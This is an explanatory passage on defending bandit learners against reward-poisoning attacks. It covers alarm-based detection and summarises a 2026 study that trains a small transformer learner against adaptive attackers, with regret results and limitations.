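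The guarantee never applies to clicks if the learner uses the safe noise level of $\sigma = 1/2$. With two arms, $\beta(1)$ is then 1.56, and a single click can't exceed the target's click rate by that much. The test could still detect a large change later, when the intervals are narrower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The learner can't tell from an alarm which rewards are genuine. Wang and colleagues mention restarting the estimates as one possible response but leave the question open. A restarted learner would face the same attacker. It could, however, wait for an alarm before it begins verifying rewards, so that it does this extra work only when it has reason to.

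### Training a learner against attackers

In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) train a neural network to be the learner instead of designing a defence by hand. The network is a small transformer, the type of model behind current language models. It reads the record of past pulls and rewards and predicts which arm is best. Its weights stay fixed during a run, so it learns only from this record, which the attacker poisons.

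The network first trains on many bandit problems without an attack. It then trains together with a set of attackers, one for each problem. Each attacker learns to lower the network's true reward, while the network learns to find the best arm from the poisoned record. A simple attacker shifts each arm's rewards by a fixed amount. An adaptive attacker is itself a transformer that reads the history and can change its approach during the run.

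The test problems had five arms with means drawn at random between 0 and 1, noise of 0.3, and 500 rounds. In the main experiment, the attacker could alter the reward in a random 40% of rounds. The table gives the average regret over ten replications. Choosing arms at random would give a regret of about 167.

| Learner | Adaptive attacker trained against the robust network | Adaptive attacker trained against Thompson sampling | Fixed shifts, trained against the robust network | No attack |
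|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained against adaptive attackers | 37 | 36 | 38 | 21 |
| Network trained against fixed shifts | 88 | 81 | 23 | 14 |
| Network without attack training | 98 | 82 | 62 | 12 |
| Thompson sampling | 90 | 104 | 106 | 9 |
| UCB | 94 | 104 | 101 | 16 |
| UCB with trimmed averages | 85 | 80 | 88 | 16 |

Against adaptive attackers, the network trained on them had less than half the regret of any other learner. The margins of error are wide, up to 29 for some of the standard algorithms, but the difference is larger than that in most comparisons. Training against fixed shifts helped little when the attacker could adapt. Robustness again came with higher regret when there was no attack, and the best-protected network had more than twice the regret of Thompson sampling.

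The experiment also included a robust version of Thompson sampling, which adds an allowance for corruption much like the wider intervals above. With the allowance set to the known amount of corruption, as its designers recommend, it did worse than ordinary Thompson sampling. Even with an allowance set for attackers who alter only 10% of rewards, its regret was 84 when there was no attack, compared with 9 for the ordinary version. In a run of 500 rounds, an allowance large enough to satisfy the theory keeps the learner exploring almost until the end. A much smaller allowance, tuned by hand, worked about as well as the ordinary version.

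Unlike the strong adversary, these attackers can't choose which rounds to alter, so on average 60% of the rewards from every arm remain genuine, however rarely the learner pulls it. An attacker like Jun and colleagues' can alter every reward from an arm it wants to suppress. Sasnauskas and colleagues tested each network against attackers trained on a different copy of it, so an attacker with access to the exact network might do more damage.

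The network has no proven bound on its regret, and its training requires untampered problems with known best arms. When 30% of the training labels gave the second-best arm instead of the best, regret under fixed shifts rose from 24 to 41. The training problems must also resemble the ones the network will face. Part of its advantage comes from having learned what normal rewards look like, and it would lose that part on a site whose click rates differ greatly from those in training.
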